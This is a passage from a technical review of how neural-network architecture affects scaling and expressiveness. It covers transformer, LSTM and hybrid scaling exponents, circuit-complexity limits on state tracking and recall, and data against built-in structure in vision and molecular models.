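| LSTM | 0.067 |

The older and modern transformers have similar exponents, although they differ in activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The LSTM's exponent is much lower, so its disadvantage grows with compute. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it.

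The experiment covers only small models, with at most 29 million parameters in the transformers and 20.5 million in the LSTMs. Even the harder of the two thresholds is a total loss of 4.4, far higher than the Olmo models' loss of about 2.1, though the losses come from different text and aren't strictly comparable. Every LSTM had a single layer, so it could grow only in width. Gundlach and colleagues chose this because two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size they tried and had an even lower exponent. A deeper LSTM might still do better at larger sizes, or with residual connections.

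Another possible limitation is that Gundlach and colleagues passed error signals back through only 32 tokens of text when training the LSTM, while the transformer's attention could reach across 128. Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that LSTMs fall behind mainly on tokens late in a passage, so the short training window could have widened the gap. Gundlach and colleagues warn that better settings for LSTMs may exist, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

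They then extended the curves to about $10^{22}$ operations, a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023. Together with estimates for other changes, this gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM, most of it from the switch to transformers. The figure is very sensitive to the exponents. When they kept the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations and made the difference in exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size at modern budgets.

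Droppo and Elibol had also found in 2021 that the loss of speech models fell faster with scale for transformers than for LSTMs. So replacing one architecture family with another can probably change the exponent, even if most changes within the transformer family do not.

### Growing a network during training

Chen and colleagues challenge the view that changes within the transformer family affect only the coefficient. They divided a transformer's blocks into three roughly equal parts, called the prelude, core and coda, and tested several changes.

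One change is what they call a boundary operator. At the boundaries between the parts, it replaces the residual stream $h$ with

$$\text{Norm}(h) + \alpha e$$

where $e$ is the output of the prelude and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add back. Rescaling $h$ counters the curse of depth. The operator needs almost no extra computation. Another change is to pass each token through two copies of the core, each with its own weights. In the design that did best, training starts with two copies and then duplicates them to make four, somewhere between halfway and four-fifths of the way through.

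The researchers trained each design at a range of sizes and measured how much more compute a standard transformer needed to reach the same loss.

| Design | Multiplier at $10^{18}$ operations | Multiplier at $10^{20}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper transformer, no other change | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, two copies of the core | 1.19 | 1.34 |
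| Boundary operator, core growing from two copies to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The deeper transformer's advantage stays constant as compute increases, which is what a lower coefficient would produce. The other multipliers rise with compute, as they would with a better exponent. The growing network's fitted exponent is 0.1168, about 5% higher than the standard transformer's 0.1113.

These multipliers are all measured. To check whether the trend continued, Chen and colleagues trained one growing network with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest compute budget in their fits and a different set of web text. Its loss was 0.03 lower than their formula predicted. They put its multiplier at 1.8, but they did not train a standard transformer with the same budget, so the transformer's side of that comparison is extrapolated. Their figure of 2.7 for a run of $10^{25}$ operations is entirely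 a projection. It extends the curves to about 100,000 times the compute where their data end, near $10^{20}$ operations, and Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits give widely different predictions over much shorter extrapolations.

Measured results also depend on tuning. Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately, including its learning rate and data per parameter. When they trained the network with only the boundary operator with the settings that suited the standard transformer, it still outperformed the transformer, but its advantage no longer grew with scale. Surveys that use the same settings for every design could miss a better exponent in the same way.

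The way the network gets bigger matters too. When only the width increased and depth stayed at 11 blocks, the boundary operator gave a constant advantage. This fits Chen and colleagues' proposed explanation that deeper networks waste a larger share of their blocks and the operator recovers some of them. They estimated how many blocks it takes before the network's prediction is close to final. At $10^{20}$ operations, it took 20 blocks in the deeper transformer, 24 in an equally deep network with the boundary operator, and 36 in the growing network. This is only a rough proxy for waste, because it can miss blocks early in the network that have little effect.

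If architecture means whatever is fixed before training, growth is partly a training schedule, so the boundary operator is a cleaner test of architecture. It leaves the parameter count unchanged and adds almost no overhead, yet its multiplier rose from 1.12 to 1.25 over a hundredfold range. The gain is modest and comes from one research group, but it is hard to explain as a change in the coefficient alone.

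By contrast, sharing weights between the copies of the core, as a looped transformer does, raised the compute needed by 6% to 16%, depending on the design, when training on fresh text. This increase hardly changed with scale, which agrees with Liu and Gore's prediction for looping. But weight sharing helped when the researchers trained on only 100 million distinct tokens, repeated ten times. Running the shared core more times then took 2.2 times less compute to reach the best loss of a larger, carefully tuned network, apparently because extra passes add depth without adding weights that can memorise the repeated text.

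### Why the studies are hard to reconcile

Even for ordinary transformers, estimates of the compute exponent differ between studies by far more than the 5% at issue. The exponent is 0.093 in the work of Gundlach and colleagues and 0.111 in that of Chen and colleagues. The fits of Merrill and colleagues imply 0.115, and the corrected fit of Besiroglu and colleagues implies 0.178. The studies use different text, tokenization, ranges of sizes and assumed floors. Exponents from separate studies are therefore weak evidence about architecture, and only comparisons within one study are useful.

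Within the measured range, compute multipliers avoid one of these problems because they depend only on the total loss and don't require an estimate of the floor. A multiplier that rises steadily across well-tuned models is better evidence of a changed slope than a difference between two fitted exponents. Chen and colleagues report such multipliers.

The disagreement is also partly about which architectural changes the claim of universality covers. Liu and Gore say that their exponents hold as long as the mechanisms behind them do, one of which is that layers make similar, small corrections. A boundary operator that alters how much each layer contributes might change that mechanism. If so, both groups could be right, but the claim would cover fewer designs than it first seems to.

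Wang offers a more general account of when exponents should change. Suppose a task consists of many separate patterns, and missing the $j$-th most valuable one adds an error proportional to $j^{-b}$, with $b > 1$. A learner that has learned the $J$ most valuable patterns still has an error proportional to $J^{-(b-1)}$. If $J$ grows as $N^\rho$ when resources $N$ increase, the error falls as $N^{-\rho(b-1)}$. The task determines $b$, while the architecture and the training method determine $\rho$. With $b = 1.6$, for example, the exponent is 0.15 if $\rho$ is 0.25 and 0.30 if $\rho$ is 0.5. A learner that misses some valuable patterns but learns many less valuable ones can do better than this formula suggests.

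On this account, two designs have the same exponent when they learn patterns at the same rate, and the design with the better exponent can vary by task. Wang cites work on artificial languages with a nested structure, where convolutional networks improved faster than transformers because their local filters matched the nesting. Wang also cites a study in which built-in symmetry changed the exponents of models that predict forces between atoms. Wang assumes that the patterns contribute independently to the error, and has proposed but not yet run a test on real networks.

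Researchers disagree about whether the advantage of mixtures of experts grows with compute. Liu and Gore predict a constant advantage. Based on earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold saving over transformers that use all their weights. But Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws by Krajewski and colleagues (2024) that predict that the saving grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. The measured progress then depends on when someone measures it, and much of the gain comes from the larger compute budget, since the design has not changed.

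The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, all with the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The gains from separate improvements also can't simply be multiplied together. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes since the LSTM, they got 21.7, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

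### Architecture compared with data

Even a real gain from architecture may be small compared with gains from other sources. Chen and colleagues' 7.4-billion-parameter network matched the benchmark score of GPT-3 13B, a model from 2020, with roughly 20 times less compute. On the same benchmark, they estimate that their design needs only 2.5 to 3.5 times less compute than their own standard transformer. Most of the 20-fold gap must therefore come from other differences, and the training data are an obvious candidate.

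Patel and Han tried to measure the contributions of data and model recipes separately. They collected a publicly known model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets range from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) to UltraFineWeb (pages that a trained classifier selected as useful from a far larger crawl). At a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

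The two gains were mostly independent. The sum of one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so an improved model's advantage did not depend on a particular dataset.

The recipes also include optimisers, starting weights and learning-rate schedules, so the 3.7-fold gain doesn't measure architecture alone. But the comparison begins with a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, which mattered most in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. It also leaves out mixtures of experts, because it ends with a model that uses all its weights for every token.

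Patel and Han give several reasons the balance could be different for large models. A small model has little capacity, so removing poor text from its training data helps it a lot, while a large one may be able to learn from nearly everything. Developers also train their largest models on up to 100 times more data than the compute-optimal amount, so that the finished models are cheaper to run. Strict filtering would leave so little text that these models would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han also had to use benchmark scores, which are noisier than loss, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

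The size of the gain from better data is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that better datasets cut the compute needed by at most about a factor of three, because most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. They note that newer datasets may have a larger effect. Data probably mattered more than changes to the transformer for small models between 2019 and 2025, but a ratio of three to one could easily be wrong for large models.

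There is little public evidence about the largest models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He adds that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. This suggests that developers have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability, but he does not separate the effect of architecture from the effects of data, optimisers or other training methods.

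## Are there tasks that some architectures cannot do?

Scaling curves compare architectures by their average loss over large amounts of text, so they could miss a task that one architecture never gets right, no matter how much training it gets. The universal approximation theorem does not rule out such tasks, because it covers only inputs of a fixed size and allows a different network for each size. A language model has to use the same layers and weights on ten lines of code and on ten thousand, and some tasks may be impossible under that constraint.

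### Shuffling five values

Suppose a program gives five variables the values 0 to 4 and then swaps some of them.

| Step | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Swap a and c | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Swap c and e | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Swap a and b | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

At the end, a is 1. If the same three swaps happened in the opposite order, a would be 4, so it isn't enough to count how often each swap occurs. Following a value through a sequence of updates is called state tracking. Many practical cases, such as following a chess game or evaluating a program, are at least as hard as tracking five objects while they are shuffled, according to *M²RNN* (2026). Tracking two objects is much easier, because you only need to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

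### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

Theorists measure this kind of difficulty with circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps it needs if gates can work in parallel.

The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. In the class NC1, gates take at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

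The argument that transformers cannot track state at every length has four steps:

1. A transformer layer does ordinary arithmetic. For each token it multiplies vectors, takes exponentials, adds up to $n$ terms and divides, where $n$ is the length of the text. Threshold circuits of constant depth can do all of this if the number of bits per number grows only with $\log n$.
2. A transformer with a fixed number of layers amounts to a fixed number of these circuits in a row, so it can solve only problems in TC0. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) credits this result to Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to far higher precision than practical networks use.
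3. Shuffling five objects is NC1-complete, which means that a very simple procedure can translate any problem in NC1 into a shuffling problem.
4. If a fixed-depth transformer could track five objects at every length, TC0 would therefore contain all of NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that constant depth is enough when the possible updates form what algebraists call a solvable structure. The shuffles of up to four objects form such a structure, but the shuffles of five objects don't. The smallest structure that isn't solvable has 60 states and consists of the shuffles of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps.

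A network can overcome this limit if its depth grows slowly as the sequence gets longer. It can merge neighbouring updates into pairs, then merge the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 updates and 20 for a million. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) cites proofs that transformers can track state over $n$ updates if their depth grows with $\log n$. A transformer with dozens of layers could therefore handle quite long sequences in principle, though any fixed depth would be too shallow for long enough sequences.

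The argument also depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, nobody has shown unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still calls proving strong limits on TC0 circuits a central open problem, and says such limits have not been proved even for threshold circuits of depth three. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a major result about circuits that only add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

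### Looking up one entry in a long list

A recurrent network can track five objects by storing their current arrangement in its hidden state and updating it at every swap, but its limited memory is a weakness. Suppose a program stores a list of 0s and 1s and later retrieves entry 36. A transformer can form a query that matches the key at position 36 and read the value there. A recurrent network reads the list before reading which entry is needed, so its hidden state has to store every entry.

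If the hidden state holds $s$ bits, it can be in $2^s$ states, but there are $2^m$ lists of $m$ bits. When $m$ is larger than $s$, at least two lists must leave the network in the same state. A two-bit memory, for example, has only four states for the eight lists of three bits. If 010 and 011 lead to the same state, the network has to give the same answer for the third entry of both, and one answer will be wrong.

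This proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, and it applies to any network whose memory stays the same size as the text gets longer. But that memory can be large. Each recurrent layer in Merrill and colleagues' Olmo Hybrid model stores 552,960 16-bit numbers, or about 8.8 million bits. The proof rules out perfect recall only for lists with more bits than the memory can hold, although a trained network may fail on much shorter lists.

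### Recurrent layers that can swap

An LSTM passes its hidden state through a nonlinear function at every step, so training has to process the text one token at a time. Newer recurrent layers update their state linearly, so they can process a long text in parallel. Some lost the ability to track state as a result. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves that early linear designs such as Mamba, like transformers, can solve only problems in TC0.

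Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid, can avoid this limit with a small change. It multiplies its stored matrix $W$ by another matrix before adding each new item:

$$W_i = \alpha_i W_{i-1}\,(I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top) + v_i k_i^\top$$

Here $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token, and $k_i$ has length 1. The changed version replaces $\beta_i$ with $2\beta_i$. To see what this does, take $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be very close to 1. The two versions then multiply $W$ by almost exactly these matrices:

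$$I - kk^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a row of $W$ holds the values 3 and 7, the first matrix turns both into 5, which erases the information about which was which. The second matrix swaps them. The original layer multiplies the difference between the two values by $1-\beta$, so it can shrink the difference but never reverse it. The changed layer multiplies the difference by $1-2\beta$, which can be negative. This factor is one of the matrix's eigenvalues, so researchers describe the changed layer as having negative eigenvalues. Merrill and colleagues note that several other hybrid models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use the original version.

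### What hybrid models can do

Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of transformer and recurrent layers can solve a task that neither type can solve alone. The input is a list of $n$ bits, five pointers to positions in the list and a series of $n$ swaps among the pointers. The output is the bit that the first pointer points to after all the swaps. A transformer cannot track the pointers for every $n$ (if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ), and a recurrent network cannot store the whole list.

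A hybrid can do this in two ways. Recurrent layers can work out where the first pointer ends up, and attention can then look up the bit. Or attention can look up all five bits first, and recurrent layers can then shuffle the bits instead of the pointers. The network needs to switch between layer types only once, in either order. Whether switching more often lets it solve more problems is an open question.

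Their second theorem covers a much wider range of problems but requires padding, which means adding blank tokens to the input to give the network more room to compute. If the number of blank tokens can grow as any polynomial in the input length, fixed-depth transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0, and hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, including working out whether a long logical formula of nested ANDs and ORs is true.

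Merrill and colleagues trained separate models on short code-like problems to see whether training finds these solutions. The table gives the models' accuracy with 128 updates, 128 bits or both. The recurrent and hybrid models had negative eigenvalues unless the column is labeled otherwise.

| Task | Guessing | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid | Recurrent, no negative eigenvalues | Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues |
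|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 20% | fell quickly with length | near-perfect | near-perfect | 22.3% | 36.3% |
| Recall | 50% | near-perfect | 67.6% | perfect | 67.2% | perfect |
| Both combined | 50% | fell with length | fell with length | near-perfect | similarly weak | 57.0% |

Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent network's state tracking dropped almost to chance, while its recall hardly changed. This is good evidence for the swap explanation because the change to the layer was so small.

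The failures of the unmodified models match the theory less closely than they seem to. A list of 128 bits fits in four ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the recurrent network almost certainly had enough memory but had not learned to use it well. Seven rounds of pairing can combine 128 updates, so the transformer may have had enough layers to represent a solution but failed to learn it. The successful models also had help on the two tasks with swaps, where the training programs included lines that revealed intermediate values.

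### Chains of lookups

On some tasks, recurrent layers can't make up for missing attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of $L$ table lookups in which each answer helps determine the next lookup. The input lists the tables in reverse order, so a layer that reads it once from start to finish reaches each table before it has computed which entry to look up.

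For ordinary transformers, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) had already proved that one extra layer greatly reduces the network size needed to solve the task. With $L$ layers of full attention, the size has to grow as a power of the text's length, but with $L+1$ layers it only needs to grow as a power of the logarithm of the length. The $L$-layer result was the first limit proved for transformers with several layers without relying on an unproved conjecture.

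Ye and colleagues extend the result to hybrids. Their theorem covers networks with $L-1$ layers of full attention, each followed by $2^{3L^2}$ recurrent layers. For a chain of two lookups, that means one attention layer and 4,096 recurrent layers. Such a network fails on long enough inputs, but a network with three attention layers and no recurrent layers succeeds.

But "long enough" is extreme. The theorem applies when

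$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L-2}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations) per layer, $d$ is the dimension, $p$ is the number of bits per number and $n$ is the length of the input. For two lookups, the exponent is 1/1,024. Even if $Hdp$ were only 2, the input would need at least $2^{1024}$ tokens, or more than $10^{308}$. The proof establishes that attention and recurrence differ in principle, but it does not apply to any text that could exist. Ye and colleagues themselves call the task theoretical and say that its practical implications need checking. They also conclude that recurrent layers bring no substantial gains, which is too general, since the swap tasks of Merrill and colleagues show a gain of a different sort.

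Ye and colleagues also prove a limit on sparse attention, which saves computation by summarising blocks of earlier tokens and reading only a few blocks in full. Their proof uses the task of deciding, for each number in a list, whether it and some earlier number add up to a multiple of a fixed value. A single layer of full attention can do this with one head of dimension 3, but a single sparse layer must grow in size in proportion to the length of its blocks. The proof does not show whether using several sparse layers would remove this limit.

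### Inputs longer than the training examples

If a network has learned a general procedure, it should still work on inputs longer than those it trained on. To test this, Delétang and colleagues trained several architectures on sequences of up to 40 symbols and then ran them on sequences of up to 500 (*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, 2022). Recurrent networks generally succeeded at simple state tracking, while transformers failed even on some easy tasks, including parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd). Tasks that needed more memory generally required networks with an added stack or tape.

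*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* notes that a two-layer transformer can solve parity. The failure in those experiments therefore happened because training did not find weights that solve the task, not because the architecture cannot express a solution.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) found the same problem when it trained networks to track shuffles of five objects. The networks, which served as baselines for the paper's own method, were an LSTM with 256 units, transformers with two and six layers, and looped transformers with a single block. None of the transformers got any sequence of 100 or more symbols exactly right. The LSTM got 99.9% of sequences right at length 40 and 85.8% at length 1,000.

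The looped transformer is the most informative case because its depth grew with the input when it applied its block once per symbol, so the TC0 argument no longer ruled out success. It still got only 68.2% of sequences right at length 40, and none at length 1,000. On smaller sets of shuffles, the LSTM made no errors, but the transformers got at most three sequences in a thousand right beyond the training length. Constant depth would be enough for any set with fewer than 60 members, because all such sets are solvable. These baselines may not have had the best possible training, but the results suggest that recurrence makes it possible to represent a general procedure and also easier to learn one.

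### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer can get around its fixed depth by writing out its work, called a chain of thought or scratchpad, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass through its layers, so it can take more sequential steps by writing more text. In the swapping example, it could write all five values after every swap. Even a shallow network could then work out each new line from the line before it and the next swap.

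The benefit of a scratchpad depends on how much the model writes in it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) reports that a scratchpad proportional in length to the input lets a transformer simulate any finite-state machine, which is enough to track five objects. If the scratchpad's length can be any polynomial in the input length, a transformer can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time.

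Very short scratchpads may not help. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that if the number of written symbols grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the problems stay within TC0. For example, suppose the input has 1,000 tokens and the scratchpad has 20 steps with two possible symbols at each. There are then about a million possible scratchpads, which is the square of the input length, so a circuit of polynomial size can check in parallel whether any valid one leads to a yes. The proof does not establish how long a scratchpad must be before it starts to help.

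Training can find such step-by-step solutions, at least in theory. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) argues that transformers can learn to solve state-tracking tasks in steps and then apply what they have learned to longer inputs.

Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, helps recurrent networks less than transformers, because recurrent networks have to process the written steps through the same limited memory. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Wen and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, recurrent networks are still exponentially weaker than transformers on algorithmic problems when both use a chain of thought. One proposed remedy is to add some attention to the recurrent network.

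The limit on a transformer's state tracking can therefore become a matter of how much computation it needs, as people who hold the middle view of architecture would expect. Writing five values after each of 1,000 swaps takes at least 5,000 extra tokens, each with its own pass through the network. A hybrid could in principle answer immediately. The limit still applies during ordinary pretraining, because a language model has to predict each token of an existing text in a single pass and cannot write notes of its own.

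### Worst cases and ordinary text

The proofs concern the hardest inputs at every possible length, and such inputs may be rare in ordinary text. A story, for example, usually changes only a few facts at a time and often repeats the current situation. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* cites experiments in which large language models learned to solve state-tracking problems and stored the state in their internal representations, despite the theoretical limit.

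Merrill and colleagues nevertheless argue that designers should make architectures as expressive as possible, provided that they remain trainable and can process text in parallel. They rely on training's bias toward simple functions to keep the extra expressiveness from doing harm. On this view, architecture matters because it can expand the set of functions a network can represent, whereas the usual argument for structural priors is that they narrow that set.

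Their own models only partly support this. Code is the main practical example for their theorems, but the hybrid was weak at code after pretraining and later led by only a small margin. It did better on long texts. On RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, with both models using the same method for extending their range, the transformer led by 95.8 to 92.8 at 4,000 tokens, but the hybrid led by 76.9 to 70.9 at 64,000. The hybrid had kept all of the transformer's full-attention layers and replaced only those with a limited view of the text. This may be why it led even at the length where the recurrent layers' limited memory might be expected to hurt most.

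## Can data replace built-in structure for images and molecules?

Images and molecules have symmetries that a designer can build into a network, while text has no obvious ones. A cat in a photograph is still a cat if it moves to the left, and a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. In both fields, researchers have trained networks with and without such built-in assumptions on very large datasets, so there is direct evidence on whether data can replace them.

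### How vision transformers overtook convolutional networks

Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested an almost unmodified transformer against them. They cut each image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, turned each patch into a vector and added another vector to mark its position. The position vectors start with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the spatial relations between patches from data.

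Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained networks on three sets of labelled photographs: ImageNet, with 1.3 million; ImageNet-21k, with 14 million; and JFT, a private Google collection, with 303 million. With ImageNet alone and no strong regularisation, vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With JFT, the transformers were more accurate. The best one reached 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional ResNet pretrained on the same images. It also needed about a quarter of the processor time (2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips, against 9,900). They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", but noted that the training schedule and optimiser could also affect the processor time needed.

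In 2021, Tolstikhin and colleagues went further with MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. In each block, one small fully connected network processes each patch of the image separately, and another mixes information between patches. Unlike attention, Mixer uses a fixed weight for each connection. Bachmann and colleagues point out that Mixer still has much more built-in structure than an ordinary fully connected network, because it divides the image into patches and shares weights among them.

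When networks were small and data was limited, convolution still clearly outperformed Mixers and transformers. *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (Cazenavette and Lucey, 2021) trained networks of up to six blocks to fill in hidden pixels in CIFAR-10 images, then tested how well a simple classifier could use the learned features. Mixers came second on both tasks, and transformers were far behind.

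### How convolutional networks caught up

Some researchers have added convolution to transformers. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) describes transformers in which a few convolutional layers replace the step that cuts the image into patches. These transformers outperformed convolutional networks only after large-scale pretraining. A transformer that kept the original patch step, was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and used about 4 billion operations per image had an ImageNet error of 20.6%, compared with 18.4% for a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation.

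*CoAtNet* (2021) combines convolution and attention in one network. Its best version pretrained without the JFT dataset reached 88.56% accuracy, matching the best transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, which was 2.3 times larger and was pretrained on 23 times as much data. In this comparison, some built-in structure made up for having much less data.

Other researchers kept convolution and modernised the rest of the network. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network. After pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet, it matched or outperformed Swin Transformers (a popular type of vision transformer) of similar size and ran slightly faster.

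The largest test came from Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pretrained NFNet, a convolutional design from about the same time as the first vision transformers, on roughly 4 billion labelled images without changing its architecture. The table compares their best result with published results for transformers pretrained on a slightly smaller version of the same dataset.

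| Network | Type | Estimated pretraining time (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Without extra data, the best NFNet had reached only 86.8%, so convolutional networks also benefit greatly from large datasets. Smith and colleagues conclude that data and compute matter most for any sensibly designed network, meaning one that is expressive enough and has stable gradients. They did not retrain the transformers themselves, and NFNet suits TPU-v4 chips better than other hardware, so small differences in the table mean little. But the results are close enough to suggest that the transformers led in 2020 in large part because they were compared with an older convolutional design.

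At this scale, strong built-in structure seems to make little difference. But vision transformers also share weights across the image, so the comparison doesn't test a network with no structure suited to images.

### How far plain fully connected networks got

Bachmann and colleagues pretrained fully connected networks on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k. On CIFAR-10, their best network slightly outscored a small ResNet that had not been pretrained. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 80.0%, ahead of the ResNet's 75.6%. Pretraining took little compute. One pass through the images took about 450 seconds on a single workstation GPU, so 800 passes took roughly 100 hours.

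The same fully connected network did much worse on ImageNet, classifying only 43.3% of images correctly, compared with 69.7% for the small ResNet without pretraining. Part of the gap may come from image quality, since the fully connected network received images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. But averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised its accuracy to 51.5%. Objects in ImageNet photographs are often off-centre, and Bachmann and colleagues take the gain from cropping as a sign that the network had trouble locating them. Convolutional networks have less of this problem because they apply the same filters across the whole image.

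Even the good results depended on data augmentation (random crops, flips and blends of training images). Without augmentation during pretraining, a smaller version of the network scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10 instead of 91.5%. That is worse than the 75.4% that a similar network reached with augmentation and no pretraining. Pretraining on twelve million photographs was therefore not enough without augmentation. A network trained on random crops learns that an object's position rarely matters, which is much the same assumption that convolution builds in, so augmentation moved part of the structural prior from the architecture into the training data.

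More data might still close the gap on ImageNet. In Bachmann and colleagues' fits, the best number of training examples grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.65}$, and the best number of parameters grows as $C^{0.35}$. With ten times the compute, a fully connected network should therefore train on about 4.5 times as many examples and have about 2.2 times as many parameters. Nobody in this line of work has trained a fully connected network on billions of images, so we don't yet know whether one would catch up.

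### What happens when a molecule turns

In chemistry, the symmetry is exact. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network that takes the positions and elements of a group of atoms and predicts their total energy and the force on each atom. Researchers use such networks to simulate molecules and materials because they are much faster than solving the quantum-mechanical equations directly.

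Suppose that the force on one atom is $(2, 0, 0)$, so it points along the x-axis. If the whole molecule makes a quarter turn about the z-axis, the force on that atom must become $(0, 2, 0)$. Its size is unchanged, but it now points along the y-axis. The energy stays the same. For any rotation $R$ of the atoms' positions $x$, the energy $E$ and forces $F$ must satisfy

$$E(Rx) = E(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(Rx) = R\,F(x)$$

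An equivariant network satisfies both equations whatever its weights. It can do this by using only distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule turns, or by using internal vectors that turn with the molecule. Most of these networks are also graph networks, in which each atom exchanges information only with atoms inside a fixed radius. Equivariant operations can be slow on GPUs, which is one reason to look for alternatives. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model of protein structure, dropped the strict equivariance of earlier versions.

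### Learning a symmetry from rotated examples

A network without built-in equivariance can learn it from augmented data. Each time a molecule is used in training, the program rotates it randomly and applies the same rotation to the correct forces. The network can lower its loss on all these copies only by predicting forces that rotate with the molecule.

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many copies this takes. They assume that an atom's surroundings extend 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and that the network needs examples about 0.1 ångströms apart. A sphere of that radius has an area of about 201 square ångströms, so covering it in squares 0.1 ångströms wide takes about 20,000 orientations. That is feasible, especially because large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms facing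 different ways. Mirror images need only two copies. But a network that treated 30 neighbouring atoms as an ordered list would need $30!$, or about $10^{32}$, copies to cover every order. Nearly all current models therefore ignore the order of the atoms by design, while some learn to handle rotation from the data.

These counts are probably too pessimistic, because a network can generalise from some orders to others. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a transformer information about the order in which a molecule's atoms were listed. Shuffling the list still changed the transformer's energy predictions by less than 5% of their average error.

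To measure how well a network has learned rotation, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, turn an input in many directions, turn each prediction back and calculate how much the results vary:

$$A(f,x) = \sqrt{\big\langle \,\| R^{-1} f(Rx) - \bar f \,\|^2 \big\rangle_R}$$

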